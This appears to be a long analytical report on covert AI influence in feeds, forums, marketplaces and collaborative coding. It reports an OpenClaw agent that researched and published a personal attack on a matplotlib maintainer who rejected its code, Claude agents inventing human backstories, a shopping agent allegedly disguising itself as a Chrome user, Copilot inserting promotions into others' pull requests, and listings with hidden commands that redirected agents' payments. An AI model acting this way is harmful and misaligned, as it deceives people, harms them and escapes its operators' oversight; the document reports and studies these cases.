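Any feed with more posts than a person can read needs some order, and most people expect software to supply it. A forum that lists the newest posts first or hides obvious spam provides a service its members would want. X also told its users something about its ranking, since they could choose between two tabs and the name "For you" plainly means that X has selected the posts.

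Users could not readily discover which kinds of posts the algorithm favoured. Gauthier and colleagues collected more than 268,000 posts from each feed and found that conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, a difference of two or three posts in a hundred. The difference was much larger for posts from news organisations, which made up 27 percent of the chronological feed and 11 percent of the algorithmic one. Someone who looked only at "For you" would have had no reason to notice the difference.

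X had published its source code a few months before the experiment. This was a kind of method disclosure, but few users can read such code, and the researchers still had to collect real feeds to find out what the algorithm favoured. X may not have intended any political tilt. The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as one in the chronological feed, so the tilt could be a by-product of promoting popular posts, but it would still be covert.

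X was therefore open about ranking posts, but the ranking's political effect was covert, at least for users who would have taken that effect into account. The purpose of Facebook's experiment was covert. People knew that Facebook selected the posts they saw, but had no reason to suspect that it was removing cheerful or gloomy ones to see how they would react.

Consent changes the ethics of such an experiment more than it changes what people notice, because knowing that someone is adjusting a feed doesn't reveal what the adjustment is. Piccardi and colleagues' participants had installed the extension themselves, yet 74 percent reported no effect on their experience of X, though that figure includes the control groups, whose feeds hadn't changed. Other participants guessed at changes that the extension never made.

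The most useful disclosure would probably be a regular comparison of what a ranking shows with what a chronological feed would have shown, broken down by topic and type of source. Readers could understand it without knowing any code, and it would apply even where the operator didn't plan the effect. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, a reader who dislikes the result and switches to the chronological feed after a few weeks will undo little of the influence.

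### Coordinated personas

The Zurich accounts posted 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so a poster almost never met two of them in the same discussion. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the danger that *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* describes, in which one operator's many personas talk to each other and to real people.

The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* identifies "synthetic consensus" as the main danger. This is a false impression that many people agree, such as the one created by five reviews from a single operator. Ranking can strengthen this impression because real users see what the coordinated accounts have pushed to the top and add their own likes.

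The influence campaigns that OpenAI has caught are cruder. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. They asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, but people were evidently still running the operation, since the operators also had ChatGPT edit their work reports. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that the company had banned accounts of Russian origin that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described community of experts based in Israel.

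In such work, reaching readers seems to be harder than writing posts. A language model can write a thousand posts in an afternoon, but a new account on X has no followers to read them. Jaidka and Ahmed mention earlier campaigns that used language models to produce comments and fake personas but drew little attention. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports OpenAI's view that a campaign's impact depends heavily on the reach of its accounts and on how well they coordinate.

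This is a good reason to doubt that easily produced text alone will transform public opinion, but it applies less to forums. On r/changemyview, a newcomer needs no followers, because posters have asked for replies and are likely to read them. The 13 surviving Zurich accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, in about four months. OpenAI's reports also cover only the operators it has caught using its own models. It has no record of someone running an open-weight model on private computers, and a campaign that passes for ordinary opinion is the least likely to appear in any report.

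Moderators who judge one post at a time will miss a swarm, because each post may be harmless. idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026) summarises the defences that the swarm paper's authors propose instead:

- Platforms would look for agreement or timing that is statistically unlikely among independent people.
- Users could verify themselves in ways that protect their privacy.
- A shared "AI Influence Observatory" would pool evidence from different platforms.
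- Platforms would limit the money that accounts can earn from fake engagement.

Checks for coordinated posting can mistake real people for automated accounts. Members of a union or fans of a band may post similar messages within minutes of each other, and a platform that hides those messages as the work of suspected bots silences a genuine group.

### Reddit's countermeasures

In the Zurich case, Reddit hid 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, perhaps because they showed ordinary signs of spam rather than because it recognised the text as AI-written. It missed the other 13, and the researchers wrote that no forum member ever voiced a suspicion that the comments were written by AI. After the case became public, Reddit banned all the accounts and promised to improve its detection of inauthentic content.

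Detecting AI from the text alone remains difficult. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) ran two detectors on 223,775 Reddit comments. One, Fast-DetectGPT, reliably recognised comments from only one language model, GPT-4o. By its measure, machine-written comments became slightly less common in forums where people seek information than in comparison forums. This is reassuring about those forums, but the comparison would not detect a rise that affected all of Reddit equally.

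In 2026 Reddit added human verification for suspicious accounts. Most members never face the check, which spares them the trouble and protects their anonymity. But the check misses automated accounts that don't seem suspicious.

Suppose a forum has 100,000 accounts, of which 2,000 are automated. Its detector flags 62 percent of the automated accounts, the same share that Reddit caught in the Zurich case, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human ones. The forum then challenges 1,240 automated accounts and 980 human ones, and misses the other 760 automated accounts. Despite the low error rate for human accounts, 44 percent of the flagged accounts belong to people.

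Wrongly suspecting someone matters less if the forum asks for verification than if it shadow-bans them, because they can pass the check and carry on, whereas a shadow-banned person may not know it. Still, some people who write anonymously about an illness or an abusive partner may prefer leaving the forum to completing the check.

The Zurich team could also have easily passed a human check, since a researcher reviewed every comment and could have completed the verification for each account. The check establishes that a person is present, but not that the person wrote the comments or lived through what they describe. Nor would it have revealed to posters that one team ran all 13 accounts. A system that allowed each person only one verified account, as some proof-of-personhood schemes intend, would have required the team to recruit 12 more people.

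## Automated sellers, prices and negotiators in marketplaces

Unlike members of a discussion forum, who expect one another to argue sincerely, buyers and sellers expect each other to withhold some information, above all their reserve price. This is the lowest price a seller would accept or the highest a buyer would pay.

### What a seller's agent may keep to itself

The bicycle's owner asks $300 but would accept $250. If the man would pay up to $320, any price between $250 and $320 leaves both better off than no sale, and they are bargaining over how to divide the $70 difference. Whoever reveals a limit first will probably lose most of that $70. The man expects the owner to keep her limit to herself, and her agent may do the same. The agent also has no duty to argue the man's case, for example by mentioning a shop across town that sells similar bicycles for less.

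The same applies to other facts about the seller's position, such as her need to get rid of the bicycle before she moves house on Friday. The man knows that he doesn't know such things, and he can test them with a low offer. But he can be misled about the bicycle itself. If the frame has a crack under the paint, a listing that calls the bicycle "ready to ride" gives him a false belief that he can't check from a photograph.

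The case is harder if the man asks for the lowest price the owner would take. The agent can decline to answer, or it can falsely say that she won't go below $300. Human negotiators often say such things. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to lie about material facts, but they don't ordinarily treat a statement about what settlement a client would accept as a statement of fact. This convention works because experienced negotiators are skeptical of such claims. Someone bargaining with software may be less skeptical, assuming that the program is repeating a limit its owner typed in. Declining to answer keeps the owner's limit secret just as well, and an operator can instruct its agent to decline every time.

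The invented rival buyer can make the man buy when he should wait. Suppose he values the bicycle at $320 and expects the price to fall from $290 today to $270 tomorrow. Buying now leaves him $30 ahead. Waiting leaves him $50 ahead if the bicycle is still there, so he should wait if he thinks the chance of that is above 60 percent (30/50). News of a real rival might rightly lower his estimate below 60 percent. An invented rival has the same effect, and he then pays $20 more than the price he expected tomorrow. False claims of low stock work the same way.

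Telling a buyer that the seller is automated wouldn't protect him from claims about invented rival buyers, because automated sellers can report real rivals too. But a marketplace that supplies the selling agents could require them to link every claim about another buyer to a recorded enquiry, a check it could hardly impose on a human seller.

### The US rule on fake reviews

The law is clearest on fake reviews. The FTC's rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 2024, forbids businesses to write, create or sell reviews that are attributed to people who do not exist or never used the product, or that misrepresent the reviewer's experience. Businesses also may not buy such reviews if they knew or should have known they were fake. The rule covers AI-generated reviews, and a court can impose a penalty of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

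The rule requires disclosure in some genuine reviews. For example, a company's manager may praise its product if the review clearly states the connection, because readers can then allow for the manager's interest.

The rule's definition of a business includes individuals who sell products, but probably not someone selling one used bicycle. The company that hosts the agent is certainly a business, but an authority would have to show that the company created the reviews its software posted. In a related case in 2024, the FTC barred Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, from offering a feature that turned a few words into a detailed review. It set that order aside in December 2025. Unlike an agent that posts praise from invented accounts, Rytr's feature could have been used for honest reviews. A marketplace is not liable under the rule for fake customer reviews that it merely hosts.

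### When one side has the better agent

A negotiation can be honest throughout and still favour the side with the better agent. The most realistic test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude models traded the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. It worked as follows:

1. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each had a budget of $100.
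2. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system, without consulting anyone.
3. The researchers ran the whole market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.
4. Employees rated the results of all four runs before learning which models had represented them or which run was real.

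They then exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Average fairness rating, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

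These gaps are large relative to the median item price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales, which suggests that people with the weaker model could not easily have closed the gap by telling it to bargain harder.

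Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence on prices. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That sample is too small to distinguish guessing from a modest ability to tell the difference. The fairness scale also ran from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other", so opposite complaints could cancel out in the average. However, the employees could compare four sets of results. A real customer sees only one, so someone whose agent sells a folding bicycle for $38 has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65.

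The agents also made things up. One agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog wrote that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a human online. This was harmless among colleagues who knew every trader was software, but on a public marketplace it could convince a stranger that a person was writing.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, estimated the financial cost of using a weaker agent in simulated sales of electronics, cars and property. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller's agent received the wholesale cost and only the buyer's received the budget. Each was instructed to keep its own figure private. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest negotiators in the test. Compared with DeepSeek-R1 trading with itself, weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more when buying from it and earned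 7 to 14 percent less when selling to it.

These percentages come from 39 products on which every pairing reached a deal, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates them. The models are also old by now. The failures that Zhu and colleagues describe are more instructive than the exact losses. Sellers' agents asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers' agents told them. The sellers' agents then aimed for that figure, and some buyers' agents agreed to pay more than the retail price. Agents with larger budgets also bargained less, despite instructions to get the lowest price they could. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would notice, but an owner who saw only the receipt would not learn that the agent had revealed the budget.

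An agent can also lose out by failing to shop around. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for one of their offers. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. The researchers put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but that range overstates the bias of the most balanced model, GPT-4.1. It chose contractors' first offers 60 percent of the time and their third offers 13 percent, a ratio of 4.5.

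When an agent takes the first acceptable offer, the customer may unknowingly miss a better later one, and a careful but slow business may lose the sale without learning why. Giving agents 100 search results instead of three also reduced the benefit to customers, by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

A platform could help people notice these losses by showing the range of prices at which similar items recently sold. The owner of the folding bicycle could then see that $38 was low, whichever model had sold it. Telling people only that both sides use software would not reveal any of these losses.

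### Listings that influence machines

Sellers can also target the buyer's agent directly. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or hidden commands to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden commands often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and invented reviews also worked on the two small models.

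Ordinary shop-page features can influence agents too. Shulman (2025), in *Nudging Our Future*, had OpenAI's Operator agent buy a pencil from a test website 201 times for each of several designs. A "Buy Now" button nearly tripled the odds that Operator would choose a pencil, and a sign of the pencil's popularity more than doubled them. A low-stock banner made no clear difference. But when two pencils tied for best on price and rating, Operator chose the one with the banner in 16 of 20 trials, so the banner may work when the options are otherwise equal.

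These experiments planted the cues on purpose. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for similar influence in over six million real listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for humans. Their measure draws on Bayesian persuasion and on a theory of how much information a particular reader can use:

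1. GPT-5-mini, standing in for ChatGPT, reads each listing and decides whether to select it or pass.
2. A second model, Llama 3.1, learns to predict these decisions from the text of the listings.
3. Another copy of Llama learns to predict them without seeing any text. Because the researchers balanced the two outcomes, it can do no better than 50 percent.
4. The information in a listing, measured in bits, is

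log₂ P(decision | text) − log₂ P(decision | no text).

If the text lets the model assign a probability of 90 percent to the actual decision, the listing contains log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85, bits of information about that decision. The maximum is 1 bit.

Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 averaged 0.645 bits. Later listings averaged 0.143 bits more, which is about 40 percent of the largest possible increase. The geometric average probability that the model assigned to the actual decision rose from about 78 to 86 percent.

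The result doesn't show that sellers have learned to make agents buy. The measure captures how predictable the agent's decision is, and a predictable decision may be a rejection. For example, the word "junk" made decisions more predictable, while cheerful words often made them less predictable.

Frey and Ethayarajh tested several other explanations. When they had GPT-5-mini reword old listings without changing the facts, the measure rose by only 0.019 bits, so AI copywriting alone doesn't account for the change. The measure didn't rise for drug descriptions, which follow standard templates, or for art and collectibles, where buyers tend to dislike AI involvement. It jumped soon after ChatGPT's release, gradually fell, and climbed again after October 2024, when ChatGPT gained a search feature that could read live listings.

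The first jump is the most puzzling part of this timeline because ChatGPT couldn't yet browse Etsy, so sellers had little to gain, though they may not have known that. All the listings also come from a November 2025 snapshot, so the older ones are only those that survived at least three years, and these may differ from new listings. But gradual ageing alone would not easily explain the result, because the measure was flat across the periods before ChatGPT.

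For people, the change was close to zero. Participants judged how well someone else could guess their choice from the listing, and by this measure the newer listings contained 0.015 fewer bits (95 percent interval from 0.044 fewer to 0.014 more). People's estimates of their own predictability are a weaker test than observing what they buy.

The data can't establish why the listings changed. Seller forums were already debating how to write for automated readers, according to Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*, but some sellers may have copied successful competitors. Among newer listings that the agent would select, each additional bit was associated with 82 percent more customer reviews, a rough stand-in for sales. The figure fell to 15.5 percent after the researchers adjusted for seller differences and listing age.

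Clearer listings may benefit someone who buys through an agent, for instance by helping the agent reject poor goods. But the buyer can't tell clearer wording from wording that exploits a quirk of the model, because both look ordinary to a person. The company that supplies the agent could check by giving it several versions of a listing with the same facts and seeing whether its choice changes. This test would also catch influence that no seller had planned.

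### Prices that differ from shopper to shopper

Unlike buyers who bargain, people who order groceries usually assume that everyone sees the same price. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the policy group Groundwork Collaborative published a test of the grocery delivery service Instacart, in which 437 volunteers put the same goods in their baskets at the same time. About three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and some at five. The highest price for an item was up to 23 percent above the lowest, and the total for the same basket varied by about 7 percent on average.

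Instacart replied that the prices came from randomised tests and did not depend on shoppers' personal data. It ended the tests later that month. The groups had estimated that price differences of this size could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. If prices really were random, most families' gains and losses would roughly cancel out, and a family would pay that much extra only if it was unlucky nearly every week.

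The seller gains a more lasting advantage from what it learns by testing prices. Suppose a shop offers a box of eggs to 1,000 people at $3.99 and to another 1,000 at $4.79. If 400 of the first group buy and 370 of the second, the higher price brings in $1,772 instead of $1,596, and the shop can now charge it to everyone. Each shopper sees only one price and so learns nothing from the test. The test also fits the working definition of covert influence, because many shoppers would have compared prices elsewhere if they had known that others were paying less for the same eggs.

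New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act deals with a related practice. If a business sets a price with an algorithm that uses a shopper's personal data, it must state near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The exceptions include:

- ride-hailing fares that use location only to work out the distance and duration of the trip
- insurers, and financial institutions covered by federal privacy law
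- discounts for existing subscribers on the price they have already agreed to pay.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation, after first sending a warning.

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, challenged the Act in court. It argued that the state was violating shops' right to free speech by forcing them to display a sinister message about practices that often lower prices. US courts generally allow states to require factual, uncontroversial statements in commerce if these reasonably serve a public interest. In October 2025, the federal judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on that basis, and the Act took effect the following month.

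The required sentence is accurate but gives buyers little information. If an agent quoted the man $290 for the bicycle because of his four visits, he would learn from the notice that his data had affected the price, but not which data, or that everyone else could buy the bicycle for $270. A regular customer who got a discount because of past purchases would see the same words. Showing the price without personal data beside the personalised one would let both see how the algorithm had changed the price.

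The Act also does not cover prices that vary at random. If Instacart's account of its tests is right, a New York shopper who paid $4.79 for eggs while a neighbour paid $3.99 would have seen no notice.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The disputes over reviews and prices concern what sellers and platforms hide from shoppers, but in *Amazon v. Perplexity* a platform objects to what a shopper's agent allegedly hid from it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. In the complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon says it requires such agents "to transparently identify themselves". Perplexity allegedly presented its agent as an ordinary Chrome user, according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*.

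In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that injunction on 4 August. Its decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer accesses the site and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

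On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September, the court rejected the company's latest bid to block the assistant and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court did not decide whether shopping agents must identify themselves. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that claims for breach of contract or other wrongs remain open, and that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose company contacts Amazon's servers directly. The ruling still makes it harder for a platform to use anti-hacking law against agents that customers have authorised but the platform has not.

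This case is a weak example of covert influence on other people. Amazon knew from the account which customer the agent was acting for, but not the agent's identity. Other shoppers would hardly notice that software had placed an order at the listed price. Amazon argued that the agent might miss the best price or product, but that would harm the customer who had chosen to use it, and the court found the evidence of this harm weak.

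Platforms still have good reasons to want agents identified. If a marketplace can't tell which visitors are software, it can't easily stop software from reserving scarce goods for hours, as Meta's agent did in the luxury-goods test. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

But identification gives the stronger party more information. Amazon already ranks the products and keeps each customer's purchase history. If it knows that software is reading the page, it can also block the agent or show it different offers. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes Perplexity's accusation that Amazon is more interested in showing customers advertisements and influencing their purchases with "upsells and confusing offers". Perplexity has its own commercial reasons to say this, but an agent that ignores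 advertisements threatens part of Amazon's business. This supports the exchange proposed in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, in which platforms also disclose how they treat agents.

For now, Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service, which the court noted its ruling does not prevent. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves the customers, who could face claims from Amazon if Perplexity is not responsible for what its assistant does.

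## Automated contributors and suggestions in collaborative spaces

The question of who is responsible for an agent is more pressing in collaborative projects than in shopping, where people can return a bad purchase. Collaborators have to keep working with what others contribute. A programmer who accepts a faulty change to a shared code library may still be repairing it years later, and so may everyone whose software depends on it.

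Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they judge a contribution partly by who made it. If a programmer who has maintained a piece of code for five years and a new account submit identical changes to it, a reviewer will sensibly read the new account's change more closely. The programmer's record is evidence that she tested her change, and she will probably be there to explain it if something breaks. On Wikipedia, an editor who finds an odd claim can ask whoever added it where it came from. An automated contributor can undermine both the use of track records and the ability to ask questions by adding text under somebody else's name, or by acting under a name that can't be traced to any person.

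### Copilot's product tips

On 30 March 2026, the Australian developer Zach Manson published a screenshot of one of his pull requests on GitHub. A colleague had asked Copilot to correct a typo in it. Copilot did so, but it also added a line to the description, with a lightning emoji and a link, suggesting that readers start Copilot tasks through Raycast, a productivity app. TechSpot (2026) reports that Manson first suspected corrupted training data or a stunt by Raycast. He hadn't known that Copilot could edit other people's descriptions.

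A search found the same text in more than 11,000 pull requests. heise's *Advertisement or tip?* adds that the news site Neowin found similar tips, some for other products, in 1.5 million. In the Hacker News thread that pavo-etc began, *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*, one commenter pointed out that the 1.5 million were pull requests Copilot had created itself, where readers would expect Copilot's words. Nobody has published how many of the 11,000 were written by people.

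GitHub withdrew the tips within hours. Tim Rogers, a product manager for Copilot, wrote that they were meant to teach developers new ways to use the agent, but that including them had been "the wrong judgement call". Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president of developer relations, wrote that the behaviour "became icky" once people could call Copilot into any pull request. In a more defensive formal statement, which appears in Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026), he blamed a "programming logic issue" for showing a tip in the wrong context and denied that GitHub had advertisements or planned any.

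The claim that the tip was misplaced is plausible. Windows Latest notes that GitHub had announced six days earlier that Copilot could directly change an existing pull request. Previously, Copilot had opened a separate one. Code that added tips to Copilot's own pull requests could easily have started adding them to other people's.

The claim that the tip was not an advertisement is weaker. Raycast denied any advertising deal, and one of its employees wrote in the Hacker News thread that he had learned of the tip there. Another commenter found that the link led to GitHub's own instructions for using Copilot with Raycast. GitHub was therefore probably promoting its own product, which most people would call advertising even if nobody paid for it.

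Different people lacked different facts:

| Person | What they did not know |
|---|---|
| The colleague | That asking for a typo fix would also add a promotion |
| Manson | That Copilot could edit his description |
| Other readers of the pull request | That GitHub's software, not Manson, was recommending Raycast |
| Raycast | That GitHub was promoting its app in this way |

The third row matters most for covert influence. Anyone could read the tip, but it looked like a colleague's advice because it appeared in a colleague's description. Copilot had marked the start of the tip with a comment in the underlying text, but the finished page does not display that comment. A suspicious reader could have checked the underlying text or the edit history, but few people would do that for a typo fix.

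Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, whether this counts as manipulation depends on intent. GitHub meant to promote its features but, according to Microsoft, not in Manson's name. The influence was covert either way, but intent affects how much blame GitHub deserves. On the evidence so far, GitHub was careless with other people's words, and the influence was slight. It could have avoided the problem by showing tips in Copilot's own menus, as one commenter suggested.

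Software can also add false authorship credits. A FreeBSD forum thread, *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, discusses reports that Microsoft's code editor listed Copilot as a co-author whether or not the programmer had used it. In the Hacker News thread, a programmer complained that Copilot's command-line tool kept replacing his name with its own, despite strongly worded instructions. False credit wastes reviewers' time in projects that review AI-written code more strictly, and makes the label less informative elsewhere.

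### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly pressured Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh knew he was dealing with software, but not who was running it. He helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, which has about 130 million downloads a month. He describes the incident on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and three later posts.

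Matplotlib's volunteers were struggling to review large amounts of poor AI-generated code, so they had begun to require, for every contribution, a human who could show that they understood the change. The research institute HIIG describes this person as a contact who can take responsibility for the changes. An account called MJ Rathbun then proposed a small speed improvement. The account ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on a personal computer. It had no visible human contact, and Shambaugh closed the request.

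The agent replied with a link to a blog post about him. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information, and it claimed he had rejected the code out of insecurity and prejudice. Willison (2026) quotes a comment in which the agent wrote: "Judge the code, not the coder." The agent later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

Its slogan has some appeal. A reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that he could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the code on technical grounds, and matplotlib's maintainers did later decide that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. But in a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had set the task aside for beginners, and that describing and testing it took him longer than making the change would have. A beginner whose code failed would have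 learned something from the review and might have stayed with the project. The rule also saves volunteers from having to review code just to decide whether it is worth reviewing.

The agent was recognisable as AI, although it did not consistently disclose this. Its page *About MJ Rathbun* describes "a scientific programmer" exploring uses for language models, but does not identify the programmer as an AI or name its operator. However, its profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji typical of OpenClaw agents, and it wrote its attack on Shambaugh openly as an AI whose code he had refused.

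Knowing that an AI agent had written the 1,100-word rant helped Shambaugh, because he could tell it did not come from an obsessive person who might come after him. It helped other readers less. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its post without his reply. That figure is his impression of comments about himself, not a survey result. Still, the post persuaded these commenters even though they had apparently read that it was about the rejection of an AI's code.

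Even with identity disclosure, Shambaugh had nobody to hold to account, because the agent, MJ Rathbun, had no editor or known owner. In the third part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he contrasts the agent with the news site Ars Technica, which had covered the dispute using quotations made up by an AI tool. Ars Technica withdrew the article and the reporter apologised, because both had names and reputations to protect.

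### What the operator later disclosed

Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. While he waited, he found from the account's activity that it had worked for 59 hours without a break, publishing the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The unbroken activity suggests that software was doing the work, but a person could still have typed a single instruction to retaliate.

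The operator eventually wrote to Shambaugh anonymously. In the statement, which Shambaugh published in the fourth part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator denied ordering the attack and described sending the agent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they hadn't read the blog post before it appeared, and had responded to the complaints by telling the agent to "act more professional". In one sentence the operator wrote that they did tell the agent what to say, though the context suggests a missing "not". Outsiders can't check any of this without the agent's full records.

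The operator also shared the "soul" document that defines the agent's personality. It included instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech. OpenClaw agents can rewrite this document themselves, and the operator could not say how some lines had got there.

A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) calls blaming the agent to escape accountability "responsibility laundering". The operator comes close to this in their statement by claiming not to know why MJ Rathbun "decided" to publish the post. The operator is responsible for the attack even if they did not foresee it, because they gave the agent accounts on public sites, told it not to ask before responding, and left it almost unsupervised.

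GitHub's terms of service make the owner of a machine account responsible for what the account does, but Shambaugh couldn't use this rule because he couldn't see who the owner was. He wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them. Such rules need not make operators' names public, which could expose a careless hobbyist to thousands of angry strangers. GitHub could keep the name private and give maintainers a way to reach someone able to stop the agent.

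### Suggestions that change the writer

Writing assistants don't have the problem of the missing operator, because a person accepts each suggestion and signs the result. But an assistant can still influence what that person writes, and readers see only the person's name.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their text and that the researchers had set to favour one side. A separate group of 500 judges rated the opinions in the posts. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone, and an assistant that favoured the other side had a similar effect in the opposite direction. A survey afterwards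 found that the writers' own views had also moved toward the side their assistant favoured, though by much less. Most people who had an assistant did not notice its slant.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, extended the test to more contested subjects, such as standardised testing and the death penalty. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of its bias or influence.

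Some participants in these experiments saw similar suggestions as a fixed text instead of while they were typing, and their views moved less. Exposure to new arguments therefore can't explain all of the assistant's effect. Perhaps people who have put a sentence into their own essay begin to think of it as theirs, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in attitudes.

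This is a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough, since a writer who has been told that an assistant is biased still has to notice the bias in each suggestion. But the researchers surveyed participants soon after they wrote, so the shift may have faded later. The researchers also gave their assistant a consistent slant, which an ordinary assistant may not have.

An AI writing assistant can push writers in one direction without anybody planning it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people from India and the United States write about everyday cultural subjects, some of them with AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. Someone reading about an Indian festival would get a more American description from an Indian author who used the suggestions,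 with no sign that software had affected it.

### How the shift reaches other readers

Suppose 100 employees, evenly divided over a plan for remote work, comment on it in a shared document. All of them use the same writing assistant, whose suggestions slightly favour the plan. If the suggestions lead five of the 50 opponents to write in favour, the document will show 55 comments for the plan and 45 against.

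The manager who reads the 100 comments has never used the assistant. She sees a ten-point majority and a real name beside each comment, and she may treat them as independent opinions. They are not fully independent, for much the same reason as the five reviews from one operator, although here nobody is pretending to be someone else. A colleague then writes a summary that begins with the majority view. People who read only the summary will find a conclusion the assistant helped produce.

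The influence on the manager is covert if knowing about it would have changed how she read the comments. A label such as "written with AI assistance" on each comment would not help her much, because she still wouldn't know that the assistance favored one side. The company could detect this bias by turning the suggestions off for a random half of its employees and comparing what the two halves write.

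Suggestions also affect how people see each other. Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had pairs of people discuss a policy question in a messaging app that offered suggested replies. People who used more of these replies seemed more cooperative to their partners, but partners gave worse ratings to people they suspected of using them. This gives honest users of an assistant a reason not to disclose it, which any community that wants voluntary disclosure has to overcome.

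### Rules that name a responsible person

Wikipedia has had automated editors for more than twenty years, and its English edition has developed a detailed procedure for them:

1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot. Its name or user page makes clear that it is a bot, and the page identifies the operator.
2. The operator files a public request that describes the task and how the bot will carry it out.
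3. Other editors comment, and a group of experienced volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, usually orders a limited trial.
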